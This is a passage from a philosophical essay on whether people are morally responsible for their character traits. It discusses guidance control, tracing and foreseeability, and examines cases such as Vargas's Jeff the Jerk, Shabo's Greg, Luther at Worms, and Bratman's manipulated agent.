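Now suppose that an illness at 25, rather than her own training, dulled her feelings, and that the coaching could still have restored them ten years later. She isn't responsible for becoming cold, but she is responsible for staying cold, because she turned down the coaching for reasons of her own. She is also still responsible for holding the conversation.

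Suppose also that no coaching exists and that nothing else would have helped. Then she is not responsible for being cold at any age. But she knows that she handles bad news poorly and that her colleague handles it well, so she is still responsible for holding the conversation herself. Fileva makes a similar point about a man who fails to be funny through no fault of his own. If people have told him that his jokes are inappropriate, he can stop telling them.

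Finally, suppose that she is alone on the ward at night, the man asks her directly what his scan showed, and it would be cruel to make him wait until morning. She now lacks control at the third point as well. She decides to answer him, and probably rightly, but she has no guidance control over the coldness with which she does it. On Fischer and Ravizza's account, she is not responsible for that coldness, although it may hurt him as much as before. (Attributionists, who do not require control, may disagree.)

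The verdict is less certain if she had control only over forming the trait. Suppose she trained herself at 25, no remedy was ever available, and nobody can take her place tonight. She is responsible for making herself cold, but any responsibility she has for hurting this man is derivative and depends on what she could have foreseen at 25. The same is true if her only control was over refusing the coaching at 35, though less time has passed since then.

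### From the trait to the act

The doctor's case suggests that someone can control whether she has a trait without controlling everything it leads her to do. At 25 she controlled whether she would become a person who speaks coldly to frightened people, but not whether this man would fall ill twenty years later, or whether anyone else would be on the ward when he asked about his scan. Similarly, a man who raises a savage dog controls whether there is a savage dog in the house, but not whom it bites after it slips its lead. People may rightly hold him responsible for the bite, but only because he took a risk in raising the dog, since he was not guiding it when it bit.

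A person can also be responsible for a trait that never leads to any act. Fileva mentions someone who is disposed to be kind but has chosen to live as a monk in seclusion, and so never does anything kind. If he had worked to become kind beforehand, he would deserve some credit for his kindness.

Fileva herself thinks that people are responsible for their traits mainly because they are responsible for their acts, rather than the reverse. She holds that people are responsible for whatever they do for reasons, which includes acting in character. On this view, we can blame the doctor for the afternoon's conversation without first finding out how she became cold. She could have thought about it from the man's side, and Fileva believes that character never gives anyone an irresistible motive. Fileva accepts that a person who could see the world in only one way would not truly be responsible for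 her character or for the acts that came from it. The doctor isn't limited in this way, because she can work out what the man needs even though she can't feel his distress.

Fileva's view explains well why people seldom ask about someone's past before blaming her, but it gives too little weight to what people do to themselves. If the doctor had deliberately made herself cold and then left medicine before seeing another patient, she would have performed no cold act that could make her responsible for her coldness, as Fileva's view requires. But she would still have made herself cold knowingly and for a reason. It seems better to say that people can be responsible for a trait through the acts that produced it as well as the acts that express it.

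### Doing nothing about a trait

The doctor decides to refuse the coaching, so her refusal is easy to regard as an exercise of control. She then does nothing about her coldness for ten years. Frankfurt's coasting driver also does nothing, but he is ready to intervene. The doctor resembles him if she sometimes wonders how her patients are coping and would look for help if she found she was harming them. If she never thinks about it and nothing would prompt her to, she is more like a driver who has fallen asleep. Keeping a trait therefore seems to be an exercise of control only while the person is monitoring it in some way.

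This may seem too generous to the doctor, since people often blame those who never noticed what they were like. Schlee describes a group of philosophers, including George Sher, who would agree. They hold that a person can be responsible for failing to notice something if her capacities make it reasonable to expect her to have noticed it. The doctor can tell from a blood test that a patient is getting worse, so one might expect her to learn something about herself from a room full of people in tears. This is a fair ground for criticism, but it concerns a capacity she wasn't using, whereas guidance control depends on the process that was actually at work. If she had earlier decided not to think about the matter, Fischer and Ravizza could trace her inattention to that decision.

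Suppose that, unknown to anyone, the doctor's coldness was already permanent at 35, so the coaching would have failed, and that she refused it for the same reasons as before. Although guidance control needs no ability to do otherwise, Fischer and Ravizza's treatment of omissions suggests that she would be responsible for refusing the coaching but not for remaining cold. In one of their examples, a man sees a child drowning and decides not to bother swimming out, unaware that sharks in the water would have stopped him from reaching her. Fischer and Ravizza think that he may be responsible for not trying, but that he is not responsible for failing to save the child, because nothing he did would have saved her.

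If this is right, control over keeping a trait requires a remedy that would have worked. The remedy may not have to be complete. Coaching that left the doctor as unfeeling as before might still have taught her to put the chart away, sit down and wait for the man to speak. She would then have been like Fileva's person who acts generously without wanting to. If so, refusing the coaching would make her responsible for continuing to behave coldly, even if she could not have helped feeling nothing.

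### Whether control over expression is anything special

If the doctor's decision to hold the conversation herself responds to reasons, then she has guidance control over that decision in the ordinary way. It may seem, then, that her action is responsive after all and that traits need no separate treatment.

The doctor is directly responsible for deciding to go in herself, because she would have sent for her colleague if the patient had been very young, and she knows why that would be a good reason. But once she is in the room, the man's shaking makes no difference to her voice or to what she says next. She is responsible for the way she talks to him only derivatively, because she is responsible for going in, even though she made that decision a few minutes before the harm instead of twenty years before it. A woman who can't sing in tune is responsible for spoiling a concert in the same way,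 if she knows how she sounds and insists on a solo.

Control over expression is therefore ordinary guidance control over an action that gives the trait an opportunity to operate. It is still worth treating separately because it shows how someone can have control even when her trait does not respond to reasons and she can no longer change it. It also usually supports a more confident verdict than control over forming the trait does, since she knows much more about the particular harm she is risking.

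A trait can also prevent its owner from seeing when he ought to hold it back. Audi (2015), in *Virtue Ethics as a Resource in Business*, describes virtues as giving people both motivation and good reasons for action in many contexts. Vices may similarly give people bad reasons and crowd out the good ones. An arrogant man thinks his own point is the one that matters, so he may not see that he should let his colleague finish. Todd and Tognazzini require that he be able to recognise the reason actually present, and his arrogance may prevent him from doing so. He could then lack control over expressing his arrogance, even though nobody is forcing him to speak.

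The doctor is in a better position, because she can use a rule to compensate for her blind spot. She could decide to hand over every conversation about a cancer that has spread, and she can tell from a scan when the rule applies without feeling anything. The arrogant man could also adopt a rule, such as never speaking twice before everyone else has spoken once. But he would first have to accept that he needs one, which is harder for an arrogant person than for most people.

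### Luther

In April 1521, the theologian Martin Luther appeared before Emperor Charles V at Worms and refused to take back his writings against the Church. According to tradition, he ended with the words "Here I stand, I can do no other", though historians doubt that he said them. If the doctor at 45 says that she can't feel her patients' distress, she is offering an excuse, but Luther's words don't sound like one. His admirers praise his steadfastness, the trait that seems to have left him no choice.

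Bernard Williams called this kind of inability a "moral incapacity" and, as Fileva explains, contrasted it with a mere inhibition. Suppose a man decides to betray his friend for a large reward and then finds that he can't go through with it. His reluctance is now only an obstacle to him, and we would no longer call him loyal. Luther, by contrast, wasn't trying to recant. Fileva doubts that this contrast works for every trait, since a woman who is trying to rid herself of a desire for power may still be power-hungry. She suggests that a person may lose a good trait by trying to get rid of it, but may not lose a bad one so easily.

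Moreau thinks that theories like Williams's, which explain character by a person's desires, cannot properly distinguish a moral incapacity from a brute mental block. In her view, someone who says "I can't do that, it would be disloyal" is making a claim about what there is reason to do, as well as reporting a fact about her own mind. She accepts that others may ask her to defend the claim and that she may be wrong. The doctor's inability to feel anything is much more like a block. It expresses no view about whether her patients matter, and others can ask her to explain only how she came to have it and what she does about it.

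Luther also told the assembly that he would give way if someone convinced him from Scripture or by clear reasoning. If he meant this, his refusal easily meets Fischer and Ravizza's standard, because he would have recognised a good argument against him and acted on it. The only reason he could not recant was that, as he saw it, nobody had produced one. On this reading, his steadfastness was responsive to reasons, and he had guidance control over his refusal regardless of how he became so steadfast.

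*Responsibility, Freedom, and Reason* (Fischer and Ravizza 1992) reviews a book in which Susan Wolf draws a different conclusion from cases like these. Wolf describes a woman who sees a boy drowning and jumps in to save him without deliberating. The woman understands the situation so well, and her moral commitment is so strong, that she could not have stayed on the beach. Wolf thinks the woman still deserves praise, but people who act badly deserve blame only if they could have done otherwise. On this view, Luther would deserve credit for his refusal even though he could not avoid it, while the doctor would be excused because she could not avoid her coldness.

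Fischer and Ravizza reply with two examples. Martha rescues a drowning child. If she had considered not doing so, irresistible guilt would have driven her into the water. Joe pushes a child off a pier, and a device in his brain like the one in Brown's plays no part in what he does. Neither could have done otherwise, but Martha seems to deserve praise and Joe blame. Fischer and Ravizza conclude that good and bad actions do not differ in whether responsibility requires alternatives.

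These examples do not quite settle the question for traits, because Martha's guilt and Joe's device play no part in what they actually do, whereas Luther's steadfastness moves him to refuse. Fischer and Ravizza therefore consider a weaker version of Wolf's view, which covers only cases where the factor that makes an action inevitable actually contributes to it. On this version, people are sometimes responsible for good actions of this kind but never for bad ones. They call this a "highly attenuated" thesis and leave open whether it is true.

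Responsiveness to reasons probably explains why the weaker version is attractive. The woman on the beach would have stayed where she was if the boy had been diving for fun. Her inability to ignore a good reason is one way of responding to it. People who can't help acting badly are usually failing to respond to the reasons against what they do, so unsurprisingly their inability more often excuses them. But there seem to be exceptions, such as a gangster so devoted to his family that he could not let his brother's killer live. If he would spare the man on learning that he was innocent, and would wait for another day if children were in the car, his devotion responds in an understandable pattern to reasons, some of them moral. He too could say "I can do no other", but this would not excuse him.

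A Luther whom no argument could move would have stood just as firm if someone had shown him, from texts he trusted, that he was wrong. He would lack control over expressing his steadfastness, so any responsibility for his stand would have to come from how he became so unbending or why he stayed that way. If he had no control over that either, then on Fischer and Ravizza's account he gets no credit for his refusal. He would have defended a cruel doctrine just as firmly if he had happened to believe it, and it is hard to see why he should get credit for having believed a better one. Many of his admirers would still find this hard to accept, since he would have faced the same danger and said the same words as the real Luther.

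## Tracing blame back to how a trait was formed

Robert Kane thinks that Luther could be responsible for his stand even if his character made it inevitable, provided that his own earlier choices had made him that kind of man. Timpe, in *Tracing and the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility*, quotes Kane to show how widely philosophers rely on tracing. Kane also requires that Luther could have made some of those choices differently. Fischer and Ravizza do not, but all three explain responsibility for a fixed trait by going back to its origins. This means going back only a few hours for the drunk driver, but for a trait it may mean going back thirty years, to someone who had little idea what would come of his choices.

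Agule (2016), in *Resisting Tracing’s Siren Song*, quotes Fischer and Ravizza's principle of tracing, which has two conditions:

- Control: at the earlier time, the person acted from a mechanism that responded to reasons.
- Foreseeability: she could reasonably be expected to know at that time that acting as she did would or might lead her to act later from a mechanism that did not respond to reasons.

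A 1976 case before the Supreme Court of Minnesota shows why the second condition matters. A hit-and-run driver said his prescribed medicine had incapacitated him. The court ruled that he could have a defence if the medicine had made him temporarily insane and he had neither known nor had good reason to know that it would. Presumably nobody forced him to take the medicine, so he had control when he swallowed it. If he had no reason to expect its effect, he differed from a drunk driver only in what he could foresee.

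### Jeff the Jerk

In 2005, Manuel Vargas argued that people often seem responsible for acting from a trait even though no earlier moment meets both conditions. His best-known example is Jeff, a middle manager who is rude, takes no account of other people's feelings, and doesn't reflect on this. People seldom object because he is large and rather frightening, and when they do, he attributes it to some fault of theirs. When his superiors tell him to inform a group of long-serving employees that they are losing their jobs, he does it rudely and insensitively.

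Jeff made himself like this. At fifteen he wanted more success with girls, and he came to believe that the boys who got their attention were more or less jerks. He hesitated to copy them because he worried that his friends would laugh at him for pretending and that the girls would find out why he was doing it, but he went ahead. His parents took his rudeness for ordinary teenage behaviour and left him alone. Girls began to notice him, perhaps only because he had a growth spurt around then. By the end of the school year, he no longer had to pretend. It never occurred to him that he might one day dismiss people cruelly, and Vargas thinks nobody could reasonably have expected a boy his age to foresee it.

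Fischer and Tognazzini (2009), in *The Truth about Tracing*, break the problem down into three claims:

1. Jeff is responsible for the way he dismissed the employees.
2. He did not have the necessary control over it at the time.
3. There was no suitable earlier time at which he could reasonably have foreseen it.

Anyone who thinks responsibility requires either control at the time of action or successful tracing cannot accept all three. Vargas concludes that philosophers must give up or refine tracing, relax the foreseeability condition, or admit that people are responsible less often than we suppose.

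Fischer and Tognazzini doubt the second claim, because a habit can respond to reasons and most jerks could behave better if they tried. Jeff is a problem for tracing only if he is much worse than most jerks. Shabo (2014), in *More Trouble with Tracing*, therefore suggests thinking of him as ethically disabled, meaning he can no longer appreciate the force of many moral reasons. His rudeness is then a non-responsive trait, and he would have spoken to the employees the same way however distressed they were.

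One might instead doubt the first claim. Vargas also describes Britney, who has a drunken and quickly annulled wedding in Las Vegas. Without her knowing it, the experience leaves her disposed to marry any attractive professional dancer who asks, and when one does, she says yes at once. Fischer and Tognazzini reply that the more irresistible we imagine this disposition to be, the less inclined we are to hold her responsible for accepting. The same reasoning applies to Jeff, but many people still want to blame him, probably because he meant to become more or less what he is.

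### How much Jeff had to foresee

Fischer and Tognazzini grant the first two claims for the sake of argument and reject the third. Whether Jeff could have foreseen the outcome, they point out, depends on how we describe it. They give three descriptions, each more general than the one before:

1. Jeff fires those employees of that company on that day in that precise manner.
2. Jeff fires some employees at some company, at some time, in a despicable manner because of his jerky character.
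3. Jeff treats some people poorly at some time because of his jerky character.

No fifteen-year-old could foresee the first outcome. It would be unreasonable to expect him to foresee the second, since he has no idea that he will ever be a manager. But a boy who sets out to behave like a jerk can be expected to know that he will probably treat people badly. Fischer and Tognazzini think this is enough to hold him responsible. We hold people responsible for what they do when drunk, even though they did not know in detail what they would do when they got drunk.

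This reply has a gap, because the employees blame Jeff for how he treated them, not for the general fact that he treated somebody badly. Shabo fills it on Fischer and Tognazzini's behalf. Jeff could foresee that he would do something that fits the third description, and he is responsible for the particular thing he did that fits it. Similarly, a drunk driver who gives a woman whiplash is responsible for her injury, although he could foresee only that he might have an accident.

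A more serious worry is that very general descriptions make almost everything foreseeable. Everyone can foresee that they will offend someone some day. Fischer and Tognazzini answer that people may well be responsible for such offences without being to blame for them, much as Fischer and Ravizza said of Fred and his phobia. They don't need to concede that people are responsible for these offences. Even a tactful person will eventually offend someone, whatever kind of person she chooses to become. But the third description mentions Jeff's jerky character, so it covers only bad treatment that his choice helped to bring about.

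The third description also leaves open how badly Jeff treats people. Suppose a colleague complains of chest pains, Jeff contemptuously tells him to get back to work, and the man dies. Jeff has treated him poorly, but as a boy he could foresee only snubs and hurt feelings. It seems wrong to hold him responsible for a death on that basis. So what someone could foresee should resemble what he later does, both in the kind of wrong and roughly in its seriousness. The dismissals pass this test fairly well, because jerks also humiliate people at fifteen, though Jeff's employees had more to lose than his classmates did.

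Michael McKenna gives a harder example. A boy deliberately makes himself aggressive and thick-skinned to survive in his school football team's locker room, and as a father he is cold and distant with his children. Fischer and Tognazzini believe their reply covers him too. But being tough in a locker room is not obviously a way of treating anyone badly, and hardly any boy would connect it with how he might one day treat his children.

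Vargas suggests changing Jeff's story so that Jeff thinks he is becoming "cool" and doesn't see the bad side of it. Fischer and Tognazzini reply that thinking rudeness is cool doesn't excuse rude people. That is true of the rudeness itself, but tracing depends on what Jeff could be expected to know beforehand. He probably still knew enough, because he was copying boys whose behaviour he had seen. If he had copied only their clothes and their slouch, and the contempt had come later, it would be much harder to say he should have expected it.

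Foreseeing the third outcome may therefore be enough to make Jeff responsible, but it may not make him very blameworthy. A lonely boy who decides to be rude deserves some blame, but not much, and it is hard to see how his decision could justify all the blame that people want to place on the manager. Perhaps they assume that the manager could have behaved better that afternoon, in which case they do not need to trace his blame back to the boy's decision. Or they may assume that he had many chances in between to notice what he was like, in which case they are blaming him largely for keeping the trait.

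### What a person should have known

Timpe supports Fischer and Tognazzini's verdict on Jeff with a general account of what a responsible person must know or believe. She meets this requirement if she reasonably believes that her conduct might lead to the later act, or if she is to blame for not realising that it might. She need not have knowledge, or be thinking about the matter at the time. How likely the act must be depends on how bad it would be. Timpe compares two equally skilled jugglers in a busy station. Alvin is juggling expensive watches borrowed from passers-by, and Bertha is juggling glass vials of mustard gas. They are equally likely to drop something, but Bertha ought to think much harder about the possibility. Similarly, a five per cent risk of becoming someone who abuses children calls for more attention than a five per cent risk of becoming someone who ignores publication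 deadlines.

This sliding scale is useful for traits because their effects are usually uncertain. We can use it to judge how seriously someone should take a risk she can see, but not to show that she could see it. The football player's coldness may do his children great harm, but the severity of that harm doesn't make it easier for him to predict in the locker room.

Timpe also needs a way to tell when people are to blame for their ignorance. He acknowledges that tracing the ignorance back to an earlier failure would make his account circular. He suggests instead, without fully defending the idea, that someone is to blame for not knowing something if most people in relevantly similar circumstances would have known it. Much depends on which circumstances are relevant. Most fifteen-year-old boys know that rudeness hurts others, but fewer might think of it if their parents ignored their rudeness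 and their classmates rewarded it.

Finally, Timpe holds that ignorance is no excuse when it made no difference to what the person did. In an example he adapts from Thomas Aquinas, a man who plans to murder his enemy goes into the woods to practise archery, shoots at what he takes to be a deer, and kills the enemy by mistake. He would have shot even if he had known who was there. Timpe concludes that Jeff is responsible whether or not a warning about his future conduct would have stopped him from becoming a jerk. If it would not have stopped him, his ignorance was irrelevant. If it would have, his ignorance still doesn't excuse him, because even at fifteen he had good reason to believe that becoming a jerk might lead him to treat people badly.

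The second half of this argument adds little to Fischer and Tognazzini's reply, and the first half would make people responsible for too much. The archer is clearly wicked, but less clearly responsible for a murder when he thought he was shooting a deer. Applied to traits, the rule would make people responsible for outcomes nobody could have foreseen, as long as they would have ignored a warning. Many fifteen-year-olds would ignore a warning about how they might behave at forty-five, which seems a reason to expect less of them.

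### Greg the Greedy

Jeff made a decision, but most people who turn out badly never make such a definite one. Shabo describes one such person, Greg, who works for a company with 1,200 employees. His superiors ask him to list jobs that the company could cut. They expect deep cuts, and he expects a bonus in return. He could satisfy them with a moderate list, but he lists every job he can find, including six that even his superiors hesitate to cut, in the hope of a slightly larger bonus. If greed were the only explanation, he would be directly to blame. But Greg is also severely unable to identify with the needs of people he regards as his social inferiors. He knows that his list will affect many people, but this does not strike him as relevant.

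Greg never chose to be like this. In seventh grade, new to his school and unsure of himself, he began to copy the popular pupils' disdainful looks and snide remarks without deciding to. He knew that the others disliked it, but nothing he did was bad enough for the school to step in. He later dropped the manner, and in his first job he set out to imitate his polished superiors, but without realising it he still divided people into big shots and nobodies. His interest in money developed only after college.

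Shabo goes through twelve points in this history, from the first copied expression to the decision to imitate his superiors. At none of them, he argues, should Greg have seen that he was in danger of inflicting serious hardship on people because he was indifferent to them. His classmates could easily have pictured him as an obnoxious adult, but not as this one. Shabo still thinks that Greg is to blame for what happens to the six workers, and argues for it in stages:

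1. At school, Greg could see that he had reason to be more considerate, and he ignored it. He is therefore to blame for becoming less sensitive.
2. Because he was less sensitive, he missed or brushed aside later signs that something was wrong. He is therefore to blame for getting worse.
3. He lost the ability to take some people's interests into account through a series of such steps. He is therefore to blame for having lost it, and for what he does as a result, although he could not have foreseen the result at any step.

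In support, Shabo imagines a second man with almost the same history as Greg. A few people look down on this man's smugness, and this restrains it just enough that he can still see that everyone's interests count. He is still callous, and we would readily say that this is his own fault, although he could not have foreseen how callous he would become. Shabo asks why Greg should escape blame merely because he ended up worse.

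Shabo tentatively proposes a compromise that keeps the foreseeability condition only for outcomes that depend on a pivotal time. At a pivotal time, someone does the kind of thing that carries a recognisable risk of leaving him no reasonable opportunity to avoid the outcome, such as starting to drink with no plan for getting home. Drinking iced tea that someone else has secretly spiked also counts, because the driver is swallowing an intoxicant, but he is not to blame because he could not have known that. Character usually forms without any pivotal time. Even Jeff's decision was not pivotal, since he had years to change course. Shabo suggests that in such cases responsibility may pass from one stage of a life to the next even though the person could at no point have foreseen the result.

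Shabo challenges his opponents to say where responsibility stops being transmitted between Greg the schoolboy and Greg the manager. They may not have to identify a single point, because each of Greg's steps may pass on a little less responsibility as the result gets further from anything he had in mind. A story retold by twenty people can similarly become unrecognisable without any of them changing it much. Shabo partly accepts this, since he allows that Greg may deserve less blame than he would if the outcome had been foreseeable.

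Greg also seems to be responsible because he was aware of what he was doing, more than because there was no pivotal time. Suppose a woman works for years with a solvent that, unknown to anyone, slowly destroys her sympathy for other people. No single day at work is pivotal, but she is plainly not to blame for her coldness. Shabo can agree, because he thinks responsibility passes on only if the person can be expected to be somewhat aware of the qualities she is developing and of her reasons to change. But this brings his view close to Fischer and Tognazzini's. If it was enough for Jeff to foresee that he would treat some people poorly, Greg could foresee enough while he was still at school. Greg is a counterexample only if the foreseen outcome must resemble the later one more closely, and by that standard Jeff's responsibility is less certain too.

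### Doing without tracing

Some philosophers would avoid these difficulties by dropping tracing. Khoury (2012), in *Responsibility, Tracing, and Consequences*, denies that people are to blame for the consequences of their actions. In his view, consequences matter only as evidence of what was wrong with the person's will when she acted. Two people who drive equally drunk are equally to blame, even if only one of them hits a pedestrian. Jeff would then be to blame for his decision at fifteen, but no more than if he had never become a manager.

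This view is attractive because it keeps luck out of blame. But Shabo points out that Khoury defines a consequence as something we can describe without mentioning the person's state of mind in acting. A drunk man's decision to drive is not a consequence in this sense, and neither is Jeff's decision to speak to the employees as he does. So we still need to explain how someone can be responsible for a decision he makes when he has lost control. It would also be strange to tell the employees that their only real complaint is about something Jeff did at school.

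Matt King thinks people can be responsible for the consequences of their actions without a special principle of tracing. As Murray explains in *The Place of the Trace*, King divides the supposed cases of tracing into recklessness, where the person knows she is taking a risk, and negligence, where she does not know but should. If Jeff knew that he might become someone who hurts people, he was reckless. We can blame him for that and for its foreseeable results, just as we would blame someone who knowingly throws a rock off a cliff above a path. In cases of recklessness, King's account differs less from tracing than it seems to. Both approaches depend on what the person could foresee when she made the earlier choice, so neither avoids Vargas's problem. They disagree about whether the later act is itself a wrong for which the person is to blame or only a bad result of an earlier wrong.

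Agule thinks tracing gives the wrong answer here. In Homer's story, Odysseus incapacitates himself to sail safely past the Sirens. If he had then done something wrong because of his incapacity, Agule says, he would have been unlucky but not blameworthy. People can acquire traits for equally good reasons. A surgeon in a war may have to deaden her feelings to operate at all. She can foresee that she may be cold to her family when she comes home, but if she had no other way to save her patients, it seems unfair to blame her for that coldness. Fischer could reply that she is responsible without being blameworthy. Even so, tracing blame seems to need the further condition that the person was at fault when she acquired the trait. This may be why the doctor on the cancer ward seemed to deserve little blame for training herself.

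*In Defense of Tracing* (Flummer 2016) argues that neither Khoury nor King shows that a theory of responsibility can succeed without tracing. That conclusion seems right, at least for traits. Without tracing, a man who had knowingly made himself cruel could be to blame for becoming cruel, but not for being cruel to anyone after he had lost control.

### Deliberate, negligent and gradual formation

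Tracing works best when someone acquires a trait on purpose, for use in situations like the later one. The doctor trained herself to feel nothing when patients cried, so at 25 she could foresee almost exactly the kind of scene that took place twenty years later. Jeff could foresee less than she did, and McKenna's football player less than Jeff, although all three acted deliberately.

Someone forms a trait negligently when she should see where her conduct is leading but does not. A father who works late every night may not notice that he is losing interest in his children. *Moral Responsibility for Unwitting Omissions* describes a similar puzzle about people who leave a dog in a hot car. They seem blameworthy, though they appear to lack both awareness and control. King argues that negligent people are not responsible for the harm they cause, and that tracing cannot make them responsible. If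 we trace a negligent act back to an earlier moment, the person was negligent then too, so we have to trace that negligence back further, and so on. If we could explain responsibility for the earlier negligence directly, we could explain the later negligence in the same way and would not need tracing.

Murray replies that the earlier and later failures may be of different kinds. A man in a bar who gives no thought to getting home is still able to think about it, but he has lost that ability by the time he crashes. He may be directly responsible for carrying on drinking, but responsible for the crash only through tracing. The father's case could be similar, if a word from his wife would once have made him see what he was doing and now nothing would. But, as in the doctor's case, an ability that he never used does not give him guidance control. In reply to examples by Angela Smith, Fischer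 and Tognazzini allow tracing to go back to an omission as well as a choice, if the person had control over the omission. If the father half knew that he was avoiding his children, he had that control. If it never occurred to him, tracing probably fails.

Sometimes a more recent mistake makes it unnecessary to ask how the trait began. Vargas describes Paulina, who has been terrified of large-toothed reptiles since she was young. She decided against therapy at a time when she was not planning to have children. On her first visit to Florida, an alligator approaches her two-year-old son in a park, and she freezes until it has seized him. Fischer and Tognazzini think she is probably not responsible for failing to save him, because fear and surprise paralysed her. If she is responsible, they say, it is because she took him there without finding out about the local wildlife.

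When a trait forms gradually, a person may be aware of some steps and negligent about others. The man who interrupts his colleague probably became arrogant over years in which people gave way to him. If he sometimes noticed that he had cut someone off and that she minded, he could foresee doing it again, and more easily. That is enough to trace blame for this afternoon's interruption back to those earlier occasions, because it is the same wrong on about the same scale. If he instead became so arrogant that he could no longer take warnings seriously, he might ignore an engineer's warning about a bridge that then collapsed and killed people. It would be fair to blame him for becoming a man who doesn't listen, but much less clearly fair to blame him for the deaths.

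## Traits that were implanted, inherited or never chosen

Tracing requires an earlier choice or omission, and many traits don't result from one. A girl may inherit a quick temper. A boy whose parents despise poor people may share their contempt before he is old enough to question it. In philosophers' examples, a surgeon changes someone's desires overnight. If these people are responsible for what these traits lead them to do, it can't be because they chose to have them.

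The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Compatibilism* distinguishes internalist theories, on which responsibility depends only on an agent's present psychology, from externalist theories, on which it also depends on her history. Fischer and Ravizza are externalists. They require that an agent has, in the past, taken responsibility for the kind of mechanism she now acts from, but not that she chose her traits.

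### Taking responsibility for a kind of mechanism

Fischer quotes three conditions for this from the book he wrote with Ravizza:

1. The person sees herself as the source of her behaviour, in the sense that her choices and actions have effects in the world.
2. She accepts that she is a fair target of the "reactive attitudes" because of how she uses this power. These are responses such as gratitude and resentment, and the term comes from the philosopher Peter Strawson.
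3. Her view of herself in these two respects rests on the evidence in an appropriate way.

Suppose a six-year-old leaves the garden gate open and the dog gets out. He wasn't thinking about the gate, but his parents are cross with him anyway. A week later he shuts it, again without thinking, and they thank him. Many such episodes teach him that what he does out of habit affects other people as much as what he plans, and that they may fairly respond to both. In learning this, he has taken responsibility for acting from habit. So Fischer and Tognazzini see no difficulty in supposing that someone has taken responsibility for a mechanism of non-deliberative habit.

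A person can take responsibility for a mechanism without knowing everything about where it came from or how it works, as Fischer and Ravizza make clear. This matters for inherited traits, since hardly anyone knows where her temper came from. It is less clear how much she takes responsibility for. The man who interrupts his colleague may have accepted long ago that he must answer for what he does without thinking, and still have no idea that he is arrogant. He has taken responsibility for the mechanism behind his interruptions if that mechanism is habit in general, but not if it is arrogance. The broader description seems better, because otherwise people would have taken responsibility only for the vices they had noticed.

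The third condition may exclude too many people. A fortune-teller's word might be someone's only reason for believing that others may fairly blame her. Her belief does not rest on good evidence, but few of us would excuse her if she stole something.

### Doubting one's own deliberation

Research on automatic behaviour has prompted an objection to this account of ownership. Suppose a woman reads that her surroundings and implicit attitudes influence her without her noticing, and concludes that her deliberation makes little difference to what she does. She may stop seeing herself as the source of her behaviour and so fail the first condition. If she ignores the research and goes on believing that her deliberation makes a substantial difference, her belief may no longer fit the evidence, and she may fail the third condition.

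How serious this is depends partly on the research. In *Scientific Challenges to Free Will and Moral Responsibility*, Shepherd (2015) finds no real threat in research on conscious deciding, which he distinguishes from research on situational influences that people hardly notice. Even those influences leave the first condition largely intact, because it concerns the effects of a person's choices, and she can be right about those while knowing little about what caused the choices. Shoppers who chose between identical stockings were wrong about why they preferred the pair on the right, but their choice still settled which pair they picked. Someone who learns that names affect how she judges job applicants has a reason to cover the names, but little reason to think the judgements aren't her own.

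### Phil

Alfred Mele's example of Phil concerns the second condition. After conversations with the philosopher Galen Strawson, Phil becomes convinced that determinism is true and that nobody is morally responsible for anything. He thinks moral responsibility is a useful myth, because praise and blame encourage people to behave well. He still cares about other people's wellbeing, acts accordingly, and does not feel his life is out of his control. But he no longer believes he is a fair target of resentment or gratitude, so on Fischer and Ravizza's account he is not responsible for what he does.

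Fischer and Ravizza first question whether Phil can really have the reactive attitudes himself. If he sincerely believes that resentment is unjustified, all things considered, he may behave as if he resented someone without really resenting them. They then compare him with an addict who takes a drug because he knows resisting is futile, and with a sailor who knows his rudder is broken. Both are passive about what happens and lack what Fischer and Ravizza call "self-engagement". They think Phil lacks it too, because he does not see his behaviour as an exercise of freedom. They admit this reply is incomplete.

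The comparison seems weak. The sailor has stopped steering because steering would achieve nothing, whereas Phil still decides what to do and does it. Fischer later recognised the difference. The addict and the sailor fail the first condition, while Phil fails only the second, which Fischer said he was willing to drop. "Taking responsibility" would then become a technical term for seeing oneself as an agent on good evidence, but Fischer thought the rest of the theory could stand. McKenna has suggested instead judging whether Phil takes responsibility by how he behaves, not by the theory he holds.

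Either change would be an improvement. If the second condition stays, a man who bullies his staff could stop being responsible for the bullying by reading certain philosophy books, or perhaps just by becoming convinced that his temper is no one else's business.

### Bratman's neurosurgeon

To test whether an agent's history matters at all to responsibility, Michael Bratman imagines that a neurosurgeon operates on him without his knowledge or consent. The operation gives him new desires and the desire to act on them. Frankfurt had held, roughly, that people act freely when they are moved by desires that they want to be moved by. The new arrangement of desires is strongly responsive to reasons, meaning that he would give it up if he had good reason to. The surgeon has wronged him, but Bratman says it does not follow that she has failed to create a responsible agent.

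Fischer and Ravizza answer that the patient is not responsible, at least not at first. In their example, Mary has always strongly supported a woman's right to choose abortion. A surgeon secretly gives her the opposite values, and she finds herself, somewhat mysteriously, opposed to abortion. She would change her mind if she recognised good reasons to. They think her choices may respond to reasons and still not be hers, because she has not yet taken responsibility for the mechanism that produces them. She could take responsibility later, perhaps quite soon, which might involve finding out about the operation and accepting its results.

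Bratman suspects that our verdict on whether a manipulated person is responsible depends on what we think reasons are. If a person's reasons come from her own ends, a surgeon who changes her ends has tampered with her reasons. If reasons are objective, it may matter less how she came to respond to them. Fischer and Ravizza reply that even if reasons are objective, a manipulator could make someone respond to them in a way that undermines her responsibility.

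Fischer and Ravizza also argue from tracing. Two drivers may be equally unable to respond to reasons, and only one of them responsible, because he got drunk and the other did not. History matters in this case, and Fischer and Ravizza think it would be odd if it mattered only when responsiveness was missing. But Portmore, in *Control, Attitudes, and Accountability*, points out that we trace responsibility back only when the thing in question does not itself respond to reasons, which explains why history would matter only then. If Bratman's patient has control now, the tracing cases give us no reason to ask how he got it.

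The appeal to history looks stronger in Judith's case. She has always hated violence, but scientists secretly implant a powerful desire for violence in her, and she hits a friend. The desire is not irresistible, since she would hold back if that were the only way to save the earth from nuclear annihilation. Bratman thinks she is to blame for giving in, but Fischer and Ravizza call this too severe. They contrast her with Fred, the man whose phobia keeps him indoors. Neither chose the condition, but Fred's phobia developed in a way that makes it his own, so they hold him responsible but not Judith.

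However, Judith may be excused because of what her urge is like rather than where it came from. It is extremely strong, it came without warning, and it fits nothing else in her character. We might excuse her for the same reasons if the urge had come from a brain cyst, or from nowhere. Some philosophers therefore hold that a person owns a desire if it fits well enough with the rest of her psychology. That theory can excuse Judith without reference to the scientists. It also implies that if they had replaced all her values with a consistent and violent set, she would own those values.

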